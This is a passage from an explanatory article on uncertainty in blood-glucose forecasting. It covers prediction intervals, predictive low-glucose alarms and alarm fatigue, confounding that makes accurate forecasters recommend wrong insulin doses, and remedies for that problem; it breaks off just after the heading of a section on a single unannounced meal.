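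Intervals of constant width cause this problem whenever errors are larger in some situations than in others. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL in quiet periods and 40 mg/dL after meals, an interval of ±31 mg/dL gives almost exactly the coverage in the example. Covering 90% of readings in each situation would require intervals of ±25 mg/dL in quiet periods and ±66 mg/dL after meals.

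### Three ways to make an interval

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally stop using it after training, but to make a prediction interval, they leave it on and run the network many times on the same inputs. Each run switches off different units and gives a slightly different forecast. If the middle 90 of 100 forecasts lie between 104 and 118 mg/dL, that range is the 90% interval.

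The spread across the dropout runs shows how much the forecast depends on particular parts of the network. It doesn't include how much actual glucose varies around even the best forecast, unless the developer estimates that separately. For example, all 100 runs may predict about 110 because that is the average outcome for such inputs, even though actual outcomes range from 70 to 150. Dropout intervals therefore tend to be too narrow.

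Evidential regression changes the network's output. For each future time, the network gives four numbers instead of one: the forecast itself, and three values, ν, α and β, that set the width and shape of a bell-like curve around it. The variance of the curve is

Variance = β/(α − 1) + β/(ν(α − 1))

The term without ν represents scatter in the data, and the term with ν represents the model's lack of relevant training examples. If α is 3, β is 800 and ν is 4, the terms are 400 and 100, and the standard deviation is √500, or about 22 mg/dL. For a forecast of 110 mg/dL, the 90% interval is about 75 to 145 mg/dL.

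During training, a narrow curve gets a good score if the actual reading is close to its center and a very bad one if the reading is far away. The network therefore learns to output wider curves for inputs that often came before large errors.

Conformal prediction leaves the forecasting model unchanged and uses a record of its errors. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model on one group of people.
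2. The developer runs it on a separate calibration group and records the absolute error of each forecast.
3. The developer sorts these errors and picks the one that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest.
4. The software adds that error to each new forecast to get the upper limit and subtracts it to get the lower one.

If the chosen error is 34 mg/dL, a forecast of 110 mg/dL gets an interval of 76 to 144 mg/dL. The method works with any model, but a poor model gets wide intervals.

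Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would have been equally likely in any order. With 99 calibration cases, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Glucose data can break this assumption. An illness, a new type of sensor or a change in eating habits can make next month's errors larger than the calibration errors.

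Even when the assumption holds, conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage. The simplest version gives every forecast at the same horizon an interval of the same width, whether at 4 am or just after lunch, so its coverage can easily vary as much as the 96% and 56% in the example. More elaborate versions adjust the width to the inputs.

### Why an interval can't foresee a snack

Like the forecast, the interval depends only on information available when the model makes it. Two afternoons with identical data up to that point therefore get the same interval, even if the person later eats an unlogged snack on only one of them. At best, a method can make the interval wide enough to cover both outcomes.

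A calibrated interval can still miss every occurrence of an uncommon event. In the earlier example, a snack followed on one afternoon in ten and raised glucose by 60 mg/dL. A 90% interval can achieve exactly 90% coverage by containing the outcome on the nine ordinary afternoons and missing it whenever there is a snack. If glucose on ordinary afternoons ends up between 85 and 135 mg/dL, allowing for the snack would raise the upper limit to 195 mg/dL. A high-glucose alarm based on that limit would sound every afternoon and be wrong at least nine times in ten.

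For low glucose, the dangerous event hidden from the forecast is a meal that the person announces and takes insulin for but doesn't eat. When 60 g of announced carbohydrate wasn't eaten, the one-hour forecast was 64 mg/dL too high. An interval wide enough to cover that error would extend down to 66 mg/dL for a forecast of 130 mg/dL, so it would trigger a low-glucose alarm after most announced meals. Widening the interval can still be useful when surprises are common, such as around noon or just after a bolus.

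### Does stated uncertainty match actual error?

In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) compared dropout with evidential regression in three types of neural network. They trained the networks on the first 60% of each person's record in HUPA-UCM, a dataset of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, and tested them on the last 20%. The networks received glucose, bolus and carbohydrate records plus one other signal, such as heart rate.

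The table shows one-hour results with heart rate included. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated and actual coverage, in percentage points. The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 between stated uncertainty and error would mean that more uncertain forecasts always had larger errors.

| Method | Calibration gap | Correlation with error | Correlation with clinical risk | Low readings detected |
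|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with dropout | 19 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 72% |
| Transformer with evidential regression | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 88% |

Dropout intervals were too narrow, and ridge regression intervals were too wide. The evidential transformer was well calibrated, and its predicted uncertainty correlated fairly closely with the size of its errors. Even ideal intervals would give a correlation below 1, because an uncertain forecast is sometimes right by luck. The networks forecast every five-minute step up to the horizon. If the correlation was calculated across all those steps, part of it arises only because error and uncertainty both grow the further ahead the network forecasts.

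Clinical risk here means a forecast's zone in the 2024 error grid. The correlation between this risk and the evidential transformer's uncertainty was 0.34 at one hour and 0.21 at 30 minutes. These values are low partly because most forecasts tied for the lowest risk. At 30 minutes, about 97% were in zone A, the safest zone, so even a model that assigned the greatest uncertainty to exactly the other 3% would reach only about 0.30. The equivalent limit at one hour is about 0.54. The results imply that a forecast outside zone A had greater uncertainty than one inside it about four times in five.

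A transformer without an uncertainty estimate detected 63% of low readings one hour ahead, compared with 89% for the evidential version. Tan and McBeth don't report how many false alarms per day the evidential version would cause. They also report coverage only for all readings combined, not for readings after meals, and the inputs included carbohydrate records. The small calibration gap is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are reliable after unannounced meals. The same 25 people supplied the training and test data, so new users might get less reliable intervals.

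### Turning intervals into alarms

Three measures describe how well a low-glucose alarm works. Recall is the share of low episodes that an alarm precedes. Lead time is the number of minutes between the alarm and the start of the low. False alarms per day is the number of alarms not followed by a low within a set period, divided by the number of days the sensor was worn. Setting an alarm to sound at a higher predicted glucose usually improves recall and lead time but causes more false alarms, so recall means little without the other two measures.

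The prediction horizon is only an upper limit on how much warning an alarm gives. *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning* (2022) describes a system that predicted events up to 40 minutes ahead but gave an average of 17.5 minutes' warning.

Lops, Racanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Multi-Horizon Glucose Prediction for Type 2 Diabetes*, based alarms on conformal prediction intervals. They used records of 100 people with type 2 diabetes, with readings every 15 minutes, and kept the test participants out of training. An LSTM forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. The low alarm sounded if the interval's lower limit at any of these horizons was below the low-glucose threshold, and the high alarm sounded if any upper limit was above the high-glucose threshold.

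The 90% intervals covered about 90% of readings at every horizon. Their average width rose from 41 mg/dL at 30 minutes to 92 mg/dL at two hours. Using the intervals instead of the bare forecasts raised recall from 28% to 93% for lows and from 65% to 95% for highs. Narrower intervals then kept recall above 90% and reduced alarms from more than 90 a day to between 21 and 31 (about one an hour), depending on whether they were for lows or highs.

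Two-hour forecasts set off so many alarms because their prediction intervals are wide. A 90% interval extends 46 mg/dL on either side of the forecast. If an alarm goes off whenever the interval crosses one of the usual thresholds of 70 and 180 mg/dL, a forecast below 116 would set off the low alarm and one above 134 would set off the high alarm. Only a forecast between 116 and 134 would set off neither.

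These intervals have the same width for every forecast at a given horizon, so they cannot show which forecasts are less certain. The two-hour forecasts alone would produce identical low alarms if the cutoff were raised from 70 to 116. The higher recall comes entirely from more cautious cutoffs.

The alarm counts are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. The test data contained 48 lows, or roughly one every four days, so if the low alarm sounded 21 times a day, nearly all of those alarms would have been false. But Lops and colleagues report that 4.5% of forecasts led to a false low alarm with 90% intervals, or only about four a day.

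### Fifteen minutes' notice in four trials

Namazi and Shakeri instead set a target for false alarms and measured recall. They tested eight trained models on 132 people from four trials of automated pumps. An alarm sounded if any forecast for the next hour was below a cutoff. After sounding, it stayed silent for at least an hour. For each model and trial, they used a separate group of people to choose a cutoff that gave about two false alarms a day. A low was three readings in a row below 70 mg/dL, and a warning counted only if it came at least 15 minutes before the first of those readings.

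On average, the eight models gave this much notice for 49.5% of lows that began within 30 minutes after a bolus and for 67.6% of other lows. The models' average results differed widely between trials.

| Trial | Ages | Recall after a bolus | Recall for other lows | Actual false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 72% | 88% | 2.5–2.8 |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 73% | 81% | 2.2–2.3 |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 30% | 57% | 2.2–2.3 |
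| PEDAP | 2–5 | 23% | 45% | 1.9–2.0 |

The bolus is unlikely to have caused most of the lows that followed it so soon. About 90% of a dose is still under the skin after half an hour, according to the absorption equation given earlier. Insulin from earlier doses, or a fall that had already begun, is a more likely cause.

Persistence, which doesn't use insulin data, also did worse after a bolus. Its alarm sounds when current glucose drops below the cutoff, and in DCLP5 its recall was 27% for lows after a bolus and 45% for other lows. This suggests that glucose was falling faster before the lows that followed a bolus, which leaves any method less time to predict them. Errors in how the trained models handle insulin may make the problem worse.

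Recall also depends heavily on how much notice the alarm must give. The next table shows this for the GRU network, with all lows included and the cutoff unchanged.

| Trial | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 100% | 97% | 89% | 75% | 48% | 22% |
| IOBP2 | 99% | 91% | 79% | 66% | 41% | 17% |
| DCLP5 | 90% | 77% | 55% | 40% | 22% | 8% |
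| PEDAP | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 15% | 6% |

In PEDAP, the trial with the youngest children, persistence gave at least five minutes' notice of 92% of lows, about the same as the GRU. At 15 minutes, its recall was 30%, compared with 50% for the GRU. The GRU's main benefit was therefore earlier warnings rather than more lows detected.

Sensor lag shortens the notice further. With the 11-minute lag used earlier, an alarm that sounds 15 minutes before a low reading would sound only four minutes before blood glucose is actually low.

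Most of the alarms were false. DCLP3 participants had about 0.4 lows a day, so with 2.5 or more false alarms a day, only about one alarm in seven came before a low. In PEDAP, where lows were more frequent, about one in three did. Some alarms may have counted as false only because the pump reduced insulin, or someone gave food, in time to prevent the low.

Recall was lower after a bolus in all 32 combinations of model and trial, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. But DCLP3 had only 32 lows after a bolus, from 11 people, so its 72% figure is very uncertain. The pump in IOBP2 gives frequent small boluses automatically, so a recent bolus is less informative there than in the other trials. Namazi and Shakeri tested only single-number forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether good prediction intervals would give earlier warnings.

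### Acting on 15, 30 or 60 minutes' notice

A person warned of a low can eat fast-acting carbohydrate or, if they use a pump, stop basal delivery, but they can't remove insulin that is already under the skin. The table gives estimates of how much each action helps by the time the low was due. They assume that 15 g of glucose eventually raises blood glucose by 36 mg/dL, as in the earlier example, and that glucose tablets reach the blood twice as fast as the 60 g meal did. Insulin absorption has the same 55-minute time constant as before.

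| Notice | Rise from 15 g of glucose | Reduction in insulin entering the blood after basal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 mg/dL | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 16 mg/dL | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 29 mg/dL | 30% |

With 15 minutes' notice, glucose tablets can make a low shorter and shallower but may not prevent it, and stopping the insulin pump acts too slowly to help much. The person can still stop driving or alert someone nearby. With half an hour's notice, tablets can often prevent a mild low. With an hour's notice, an ordinary snack may be enough, the person can postpone exercise, and stopping basal insulin begins to help, but forecasts rarely give a reliable warning that early.

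*Italian Contributions to the Development of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (2012) uses one simulated night to illustrate the benefit of earlier treatment. When the patient ate 15 g of carbohydrate at 4:05, as the sensor reading crossed the low threshold, glucose stayed low for an hour. When a forecast prompted the same snack at 3:25, glucose never became low.

Many studies use a 30-minute horizon, which *A machine-learning approach to predict postprandial hypoglycemia* (2019) describes as a compromise that keeps forecasts acceptably accurate and leaves time for carbohydrate to work. Acting early on a false alarm also has a downside. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* (2018) notes that someone who eats after a predictive alarm can end up with high glucose if the pump has already suspended insulin.

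### Alarm fatigue

An alarm works only if someone responds to it, and alarm fatigue means that people respond less, or switch alarms off, after too many false or unnecessary ones. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes and their families. The share of participants with alarm fatigue ranged from none in a few studies to half or more in others. The studies measured it in different ways, so this range is weak evidence of how common it is.

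In one survey, about a quarter of parents and caregivers said they didn't respond when a sensor's alarm went off repeatedly. In another study, half of the people who had stopped using their CGM cited too many alarms as a reason. Unnecessary alarms often come from false low readings caused by sleeping on the sensor.

Adults also have mixed experiences. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* reports that 43% of 838 surveyed users of diabetes technology had alarms several times a day. This was more common among people with automated pumps (49%) than among those with only a CGM (32%). Overall, 29% found alarms often or always disruptive, but 58% found them often or always effective. These figures cover all device alarms, not just low-glucose warnings.

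Alarms are especially important at night because a sleeping person may not notice symptoms, but many people sleep through the alarms. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* (2022) cites a study of 40 people wearing an early glucose monitor, in which 71% did not react to the alarm during the night. A partner or parent may wake instead, so they often bear the burden of false alarms.

Alarms that don't use a forecast are already fairly accurate. In *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (2022), alerts set at 70 mg/dL on arm-worn sensors were correct 87% of the time and detected 89% of lows. At 55 mg/dL, only 51% of alerts were correct. A predictive alarm has to give enough extra warning time to justify its additional false alarms.

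One way to limit alarms is to warn only of more serious lows that are about to happen. The Dexcom G6 sensor sounds an alert when it predicts 55 mg/dL or below within 20 minutes. Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, followed 1,424 people for 30 days before and after they switched to the G6 from an older model without the alert. The alert sounded 0.6 to 0.9 times a day on average, and more than 97% of G6 users kept it on.

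Among people whose ordinary low alert was set at 70 mg/dL, time below 54 mg/dL fell from 1.0% to 0.6%, or from about 14 to 9 minutes a day. Among those with the alert set at 80, it fell from about 9 to 6 minutes. Time above 250 mg/dL also fell, so people don't seem to have avoided lows by eating too much. However, the study had no control group, left out people who had disabled the alert, and was done entirely by Dexcom employees. The change of sensor or other alert settings may explain part of the improvement.

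## Why an accurate forecast can recommend the wrong dose

A low-glucose alarm needs a forecast of what will happen under a person's usual treatment. Choosing an insulin dose means comparing forecasts for several doses, but only the forecast for the dose taken can be checked against sensor readings. A model can therefore do well in every accuracy test described so far and still predict that extra insulin will raise glucose.

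### Usual treatment and a chosen dose

An ordinary forecast describes what usually followed similar records, including similar doses. A counterfactual forecast describes what would follow if someone set the dose, whatever the person or pump would otherwise have chosen. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, mark the difference with the symbol do(), which comes from the mathematics of causation:

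Ordinary forecast = expected glucose given (history, dose = d)

Counterfactual forecast = expected glucose given (history, do(dose = d))

An accurate forecast can recommend the wrong dose because people and pumps give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Larger doses therefore tend to come before higher glucose, even though insulin lowers it. The high or rising glucose that prompted the dose creates this association, not the dose itself. Statisticians call this confounding.

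### An invented example

Suppose a person's glucose, insulin and food records look the same at 7 pm on 100 evenings, but on half of those evenings they have just eaten a snack that they didn't log. Without more insulin, their glucose four hours later would be 260 mg/dL on the snack evenings and 160 mg/dL on the others. Each unit of insulin lowers glucose at that point by 30 mg/dL. The person knows about the snack, so they take 2 units on the snack evenings and none on the others.

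On these evenings, glucose is 200 mg/dL after 2 units and 160 mg/dL after none, so a model trained on them learns that each unit raises glucose by 20 mg/dL.

| Evening | Extra insulin | Model's forecast (mg/dL) | True result (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 2 units (usual) | 200 | 200 |
| Snack | None | 160 | 260 |
| No snack | None (usual) | 160 | 160 |
| No snack | 2 units | 200 | 100 |

The forecasts for the usual doses are perfect. But suppose an app uses the model to pick the dose whose forecast is closest to 110 mg/dL. On an evening when the person eats a snack, the app recommends no insulin, and glucose reaches 260 mg/dL instead of 200.

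The error is more dangerous when glucose is heading lower. If the model correctly forecasts 90 mg/dL without insulin and then applies the same rule, the app recommends 1 unit to bring glucose up to 110 mg/dL, but glucose actually falls to 60 mg/dL.

Choosing a model by accuracy would also mean rejecting a better one. A model that used insulin's true effect but had no record of the snack would forecast 210 mg/dL without insulin (the average of 260 and 160) and 150 mg/dL with 2 units. Under the person's usual treatment, its forecasts would be 50 mg/dL too low on snack evenings and 50 mg/dL too high on the others. Its RMSE would be 50 mg/dL, compared with zero for the model that has insulin's effect backwards.

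### What a counterfactual forecast requires

*SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) and its predecessor, *SSM-CGM*, set out three conditions for giving such forecasts a causal meaning:

- Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the result of the recorded dose. A kinked infusion set breaks this condition.
- Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same record, the dose does not depend on anything else that affects glucose. The unlogged snack breaks this one.
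- Positivity means that people with that record sometimes took each of the doses under comparison. If a pump always gives 2 units in a certain situation, its data contain no evidence about 4.

Real patient records often contain too little information to isolate insulin's effect on glucose. When *SSMCGM-Stream* varied the insulin dose in its model, predicted glucose first rose and then fell further at higher doses. The paper warns against reading this as insulin's effect, because isolated correction boluses occurred in only about a third of cases. The same model plausibly predicted that glucose would rise less after a 40 g meal if a 3-unit bolus came before the food. A plausible prediction about timing is therefore weak evidence that the model is right about dose.

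### When food and insulin always go together

Logging every snack would not solve the problem if the person always doses by the same formula. Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 3 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30 mg/dL, and the person always takes 1 unit per 10 g. The two effects then cancel after every meal. Many wrong estimates of these effects would fit the records as well as the true values do.

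| Rule | 60 g and 6 units (usual) | 60 g and 3 units | No food and 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | No change | +90 mg/dL | −90 mg/dL |
| Neither food nor insulin has any effect | No change | No change | No change |
| Each gram lowers glucose by 1, each unit raises it by 10 | No change | −30 mg/dL | +30 mg/dL |

More meals with the same ratio would not help a model choose between these rules. It needs examples in which the ratio differs.

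### A more accurate forecaster that chose worse doses

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) showed the consequences in a simulation of 10 adults with type 1 diabetes. The simulated adults calculated their meal boluses with a standard formula, using carbohydrate counts that were up to 20% off. The researchers trained an LSTM on 70 days of each adult's data and compared it with the forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin delivery system. Loop's forecaster uses preset rules to calculate the effects of food and insulin separately.

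The researchers then used each forecaster to choose meal boluses. At every meal, the software drew 50 possible doses at random, forecast four hours of glucose for each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

| Measure | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute RMSE, usual doses (mg/dL) | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| 30-minute RMSE, candidate doses (mg/dL) | 20.69 | 23.98 |
| Four-hour RMSE, candidate doses (mg/dL) | 54.06 | 49.91 |
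| Four-hour RMSE, familiar pairings of food and insulin (mg/dL) | 22.73 | 48.69 |
| Four-hour RMSE, unfamiliar pairings (mg/dL) | 62.83 | 50.40 |
| Time in range | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.34% | 2.56% |

The LSTM's advantage in accuracy disappeared when it forecast the results of unusual doses. Its four-hour error was less than half of Loop's on familiar pairings but almost tripled on unfamiliar ones, while Loop's barely changed. Judging from the overall errors, about 70% of the candidate forecasts involved unfamiliar pairings, so the LSTM's accuracy on familiar ones did little to reduce its overall error.

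The difference in time in range is about two hours and 10 minutes a day. Time with low glucose was also longer with the LSTM, about 62 minutes a day compared with 37. A 30-minute test would not have revealed the problem even with candidate doses, because the LSTM's forecasts were still more accurate at that horizon.

When the researchers also gave the LSTM cases with insulin but no food, it tended to predict that glucose would rise. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that rule-based forecasters are better in general, and they expect learned models to overtake them once training separates the effects of insulin and food. Their test covered only 10 simulated adults, one way of choosing doses, and mealtime boluses.

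### The same reversal in one person's records

In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) found the problem in real data. They trained two LSTMs on six weeks of records from one person in OhioT1DM and tested them on that person's last 10 days of data. One network received glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data directly, while the other had a fixed preprocessing step designed to help it learn the correct effects of insulin and food.

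The direct network and the one with preprocessing were almost equally accurate, with RMSEs of 33.16 and 33.45 mg/dL at one hour. The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a forecast, to examine both networks. More insulin raised the direct network's glucose forecast, whereas in the network with preprocessing, insulin mostly lowered the forecast and carbohydrate raised it.

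To see how this affected dosing, Prendin and colleagues fitted a physiological model to five periods after meals and replayed them with the correction boluses that each network recommended. The direct network recommended none, so time in range stayed at 60.9%. With 30-minute forecasts from the other network, time in range rose to 80.7%. Five periods from one person cannot show how often this would happen, but they show that a difference of 0.3 mg/dL in RMSE is not a useful guide to which network to trust for insulin dosing.

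SHAP is a useful check, but it cannot prove that a model has learned the right effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, cautions that correlations between inputs can affect such explanations, and food and insulin are strongly correlated. Changing the dose entered into the model and examining the new forecast is a more direct test.

### Testing changed insulin plans

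Lee and colleagues suggested that the problem might be milder in data from automated pumps, where insulin follows food less closely. Namazi and Shakeri trained forecasters on simulated data from one such pump, a version of Control-IQ, and still found reversed effects.

The researchers created 80 test episodes from 20 simulated adults whose data they had kept out of training. For each episode, they ran the simulator several times with the same history and future meals, changing only the insulin. In eight plans, they multiplied the pump's basal rate by between zero and four, and in thirteen others they added a bolus of between zero and three times the person's average. They then compared the effect each model predicted with the true effect, which is the difference from the original run.

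One of the seven trained models, DLinear, forecasts glucose without using insulin data, so it always predicts that insulin has no effect. Its error in predicting insulin's effect therefore equals the typical size of the true effect. The table compares this error with those of the other six models, in mg/dL.

| Insulin changed | Time after the change | Typical true effect | Error in the predicted effect | Correct direction |
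|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal | 60 minutes | 1.4 | 32–80 | 1.1–11.1% |
| Basal | 120 minutes | 14 | 55–107 | 0–4.8% |
| Basal | 240 minutes | 52 | 87–141 | 4.7–9.5% |
| Bolus | 60 minutes | 9 | 16–92 | 8.1–25.3% |
| Bolus | 120 minutes | 27 | 30–43 | 13.3–45.6% |
| Bolus | 240 minutes | 37 | 26–39 | 47.8–85.7% |

For basal insulin, all six models did worse than assuming that insulin has no effect. They had learned a strong effect in the wrong direction. Bolus forecasts were mostly wrong for the first two hours but had improved by four hours, when ARIMAX, a linear model, had the right direction in 85.7% of cases. ARIMAX also had the largest errors for basal insulin, so using a simpler model did not avoid the problem.

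The training records explain much of this. In the ordinary simulated data, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, while in the controlled runs it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Each extra unit of bolus insulin was associated with glucose 7.5 mg/dL higher in the ordinary data and lowered it by 3.3 mg/dL in the controlled runs. The misleading association was larger relative to the true effect for basal insulin, and Namazi and Shakeri suggest that this may be why basal forecasts were worse.

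Giving the models the pump's planned insulin delivery for the whole four hours probably strengthened the false association. The models need this input to compare doses, but in the training records the pump had set the delivery in response to glucose during those same hours. A high basal rate at 9 pm was a clue that glucose had been high shortly before. This clue improves forecasts under ordinary treatment, but it has no value when someone chooses the rate in advance.

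### From a wrong effect to a wrong dose

Namazi and Shakeri next had each model choose from the same plans, plus the pump's original plan. They scored glucose with a risk index that is zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 8 at 70 or 180, and about 22 at 50 or 250. The best plan was the one with the lowest average risk over four hours in the simulator. The table shows how often each method picked the best plan and how much extra risk its choices caused on average.

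| Method | Best basal plan chosen | Extra risk, basal | Best bolus chosen | Extra risk, bolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the pump's original plan | 7.5% | 3.0 | 3.75% | 3.9 |
| ARIMAX | 3.75% | 4.9 | 6.25% | 3.8 |
| GRU | 6.25% | 4.7 | 8.75% | 3.1 |
| PatchMLP | 11.25% | 4.7 | 30% | 1.9 |
| PatchMLP with a glucose-specific loss | 5% | 4.7 | 31.25% | 1.7 |
| Always choosing the largest increase | 47.5% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 1.2 |

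Random guessing would find the best of the nine basal options 11% of the time, so no model did meaningfully better than chance. Following any of the seven trained models also led to more risk than leaving the pump's basal plan alone. In 38 episodes the best choice was to quadruple basal insulin, but each of the six models that respond to insulin recommended stopping it in 20 to 36 of those episodes.

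Recommending too much insulin would be more dangerous than recommending too little. In four of the six episodes where stopping basal insulin was the best choice, AttenGluco, a transformer, recommended doubling or tripling it.

A model can correctly predict a bolus's effect at four hours and still recommend the wrong dose. ARIMAX added no bolus in 67 of the 80 episodes, although it usually predicted correctly that a bolus would lower glucose by the end of the four hours. This is probably because the risk score covers the whole period, and ARIMAX wrongly predicted a large rise in glucose during the first two hours.

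### How far to trust the dosing test

The best fixed rule in the table is to quadruple basal insulin or add three average boluses every time, which would be reckless for a real person. Its success shows a weakness in the scoring, which ignores any low glucose after the simulation ends at four hours. About 44% of the basal insulin delivered over those four hours would still be under the skin at the end, according to the absorption equation used earlier.

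The reference also knows every future meal and can try every dose in the simulator before choosing, so no live system could match it. Namazi and Shakeri say that their results are not dosing recommendations and do not show that Control-IQ gives too little insulin. When they repeated the test with increases capped at twice the reference dose, the models' basal choices still caused extra risk of 3.0 to 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the pump's own plan.

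These weaknesses affect the dose rankings much more than the finding about direction, because whether more insulin lowers glucose does not depend on the risk score or on what happens after four hours. But all the patients were simulated, so the size of the problem in real pump data is unknown. A real system would also have delivery limits that could block some of the worst recommendations.

### Remedy 1: vary the doses

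The most direct remedy is to train on doses that do not depend on glucose or food. In the invented example, suppose a coin toss decided each evening whether the person took 2 units of insulin or none. Average glucose would be 150 mg/dL with insulin and 210 without it, so a model would learn the correct effect of −30 mg/dL per unit, even with no record of the snacks.

In real people, only small variations around a safe dose would be acceptable, and their effects take time to measure. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a 5-unit bolus is raised or lowered by half a unit. If each unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, the two groups should differ by 30 mg/dL on average. If other influences give the four-hour glucose readings a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, 100 boluses, or about a month of meals, would estimate that difference with a standard error of 10 mg/dL. This would measure only the average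 effect, which may change with exercise, illness or time of day.

Simulators allow much larger variations at no risk. Namazi and Shakeri released their simulated data with changed insulin plans, but they trained their own models only on ordinary treatment, so they did not test this remedy. A model trained on simulated data would also learn the simulator's response to insulin, which may differ from a real person's.

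### Remedy 2: build in physiology

Researchers can instead restrict what a model can learn. Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens (2023), in *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables*, separated the effect of occasional inputs such as boluses from the rest of the forecast and used medical knowledge to limit that effect. On simulated data, this lowered RMSE from 14.14 to 13.07 mg/dL, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The advantage shrank as they added errors to the input records. A small gain in accuracy does not establish that a model recommends better doses.

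Hybrid models combine physiological equations with a neural network. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) compared forecasts from an early hybrid, an LSTM and a fixed simulator, with and without a 50 g meal and an 8-unit bolus. The LSTM responded to the meal but hardly to insulin. The fixed simulator overreacted to insulin, predicting that glucose would fall to zero within three to four hours. The hybrid's forecasts correctly rose after food and fell after insulin, but nobody could check the size of those responses because the meals and doses were hypothetical.

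A model with physiological structure can still predict that glucose will move in the wrong direction after insulin or food. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues built a hybrid that keeps the compartments of the Hovorka model but replaces its equations with small neural networks. The structure limits which quantities can affect one another, but it doesn't fix the sign of the effects each network learns. In their test, the hybrid's responses to added insulin and food had the right direction only about three-quarters of the time.

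### Remedy 3: train for control

Training for control rewards a model for comparing doses correctly as well as for matching recorded glucose, which is the goal of ordinary training. Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens pursued this aim in 2024 in *Learning control-ready forecasters for blood glucose management*, and Zou, Levine and colleagues published a ranking method the same year. The ranking method makes several forecasts from the same history, for example with 0, 2.5 and 5 extra units of insulin, and penalizes the model if the forecast with the least insulin does not have the highest average glucose.

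The latest approach, by Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues, penalizes wrong effects directly. During training, the method measures the effect E on predicted glucose of slightly more insulin or carbohydrate at each step. It then compares E with a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

Penalty = max(0, L − E) + max(0, E − U)

Both limits are negative for insulin and positive for carbohydrate. If the insulin limits were −50 and −5 mg/dL, for example, an effect of −30 would have no penalty and an effect of +10 would have a penalty of 15. A model that ignores insulin would have an effect of zero and a penalty of 5.

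The researchers tested this on simulated adults by adding either 2 units of insulin or 50 g of carbohydrate to the plan. In the table, "correct order" means that the forecast with extra insulin was below the original forecast at the same moment, and the forecast with extra carbohydrate was above it. The RMSE covers every step up to two hours.

| Model | Two-hour RMSE (mg/dL) | Correct direction | Correct order | Average response to 2 units (mg/dL) |
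|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method without the penalty | 18.3 | 48% | 0.2% | 15.8 |
| New method with the penalty | 23.4 | 94% | 92% | 7.5 |
| Hovorka-based hybrid, some ranking | 19.4 | 76% | 61% | 2.9 |
| LSTM, mostly ranking | 13.1 | 90% | 80% | 3.3 |
| Convolutional network, ranking only | 62.0 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |

Without the penalty, the new method was more accurate but almost never predicted both effects in the right direction. Adding the penalty corrected most of these errors but raised the two-hour forecast error by 28%. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the false association between insulin and high glucose helps predict glucose under ordinary treatment.

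Predicting the right direction and order is not enough either. The network in the last row, trained only on ranking, got every comparison right, but its forecasts were useless, with an error of 62 mg/dL. A dose recommendation also depends on the size of the effect. Among the models that combined reasonable accuracy with some training on dose effects, the average response to the same 2 units ranged from 2.9 to 7.5 mg/dL, and the study did not compare these responses with the simulator's true response.

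The penalty also trains the model on much the same property that the test measures, so a high score is less impressive than it looks. Two hours is a short time to judge insulin's effect. The limits are the same for everyone, although a unit of insulin lowers glucose much more in some people than in others. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues have yet to test the method on real patients' data, and they did not measure whether it leads to better doses.

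## How insulin delivery systems cope with wrong forecasts

Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems use controllers, programs that set the dose based on glucose forecasts. These forecasts fail badly after unannounced meals, so one could argue that the controllers will give badly wrong doses and that the systems must therefore be unsafe.

Insulin delivery systems usually cope with wrong forecasts through feedback. The controller makes a new forecast every few minutes and gives only a little insulin based on each one. It also has a maximum dose and can suspend delivery when it predicts low glucose. If a forecast was wrong, the next glucose readings show the error and the controller adjusts delivery. Feedback is limited because a pump can add or withhold insulin but cannot remove what it has already given.

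### One unannounced meal, step by step

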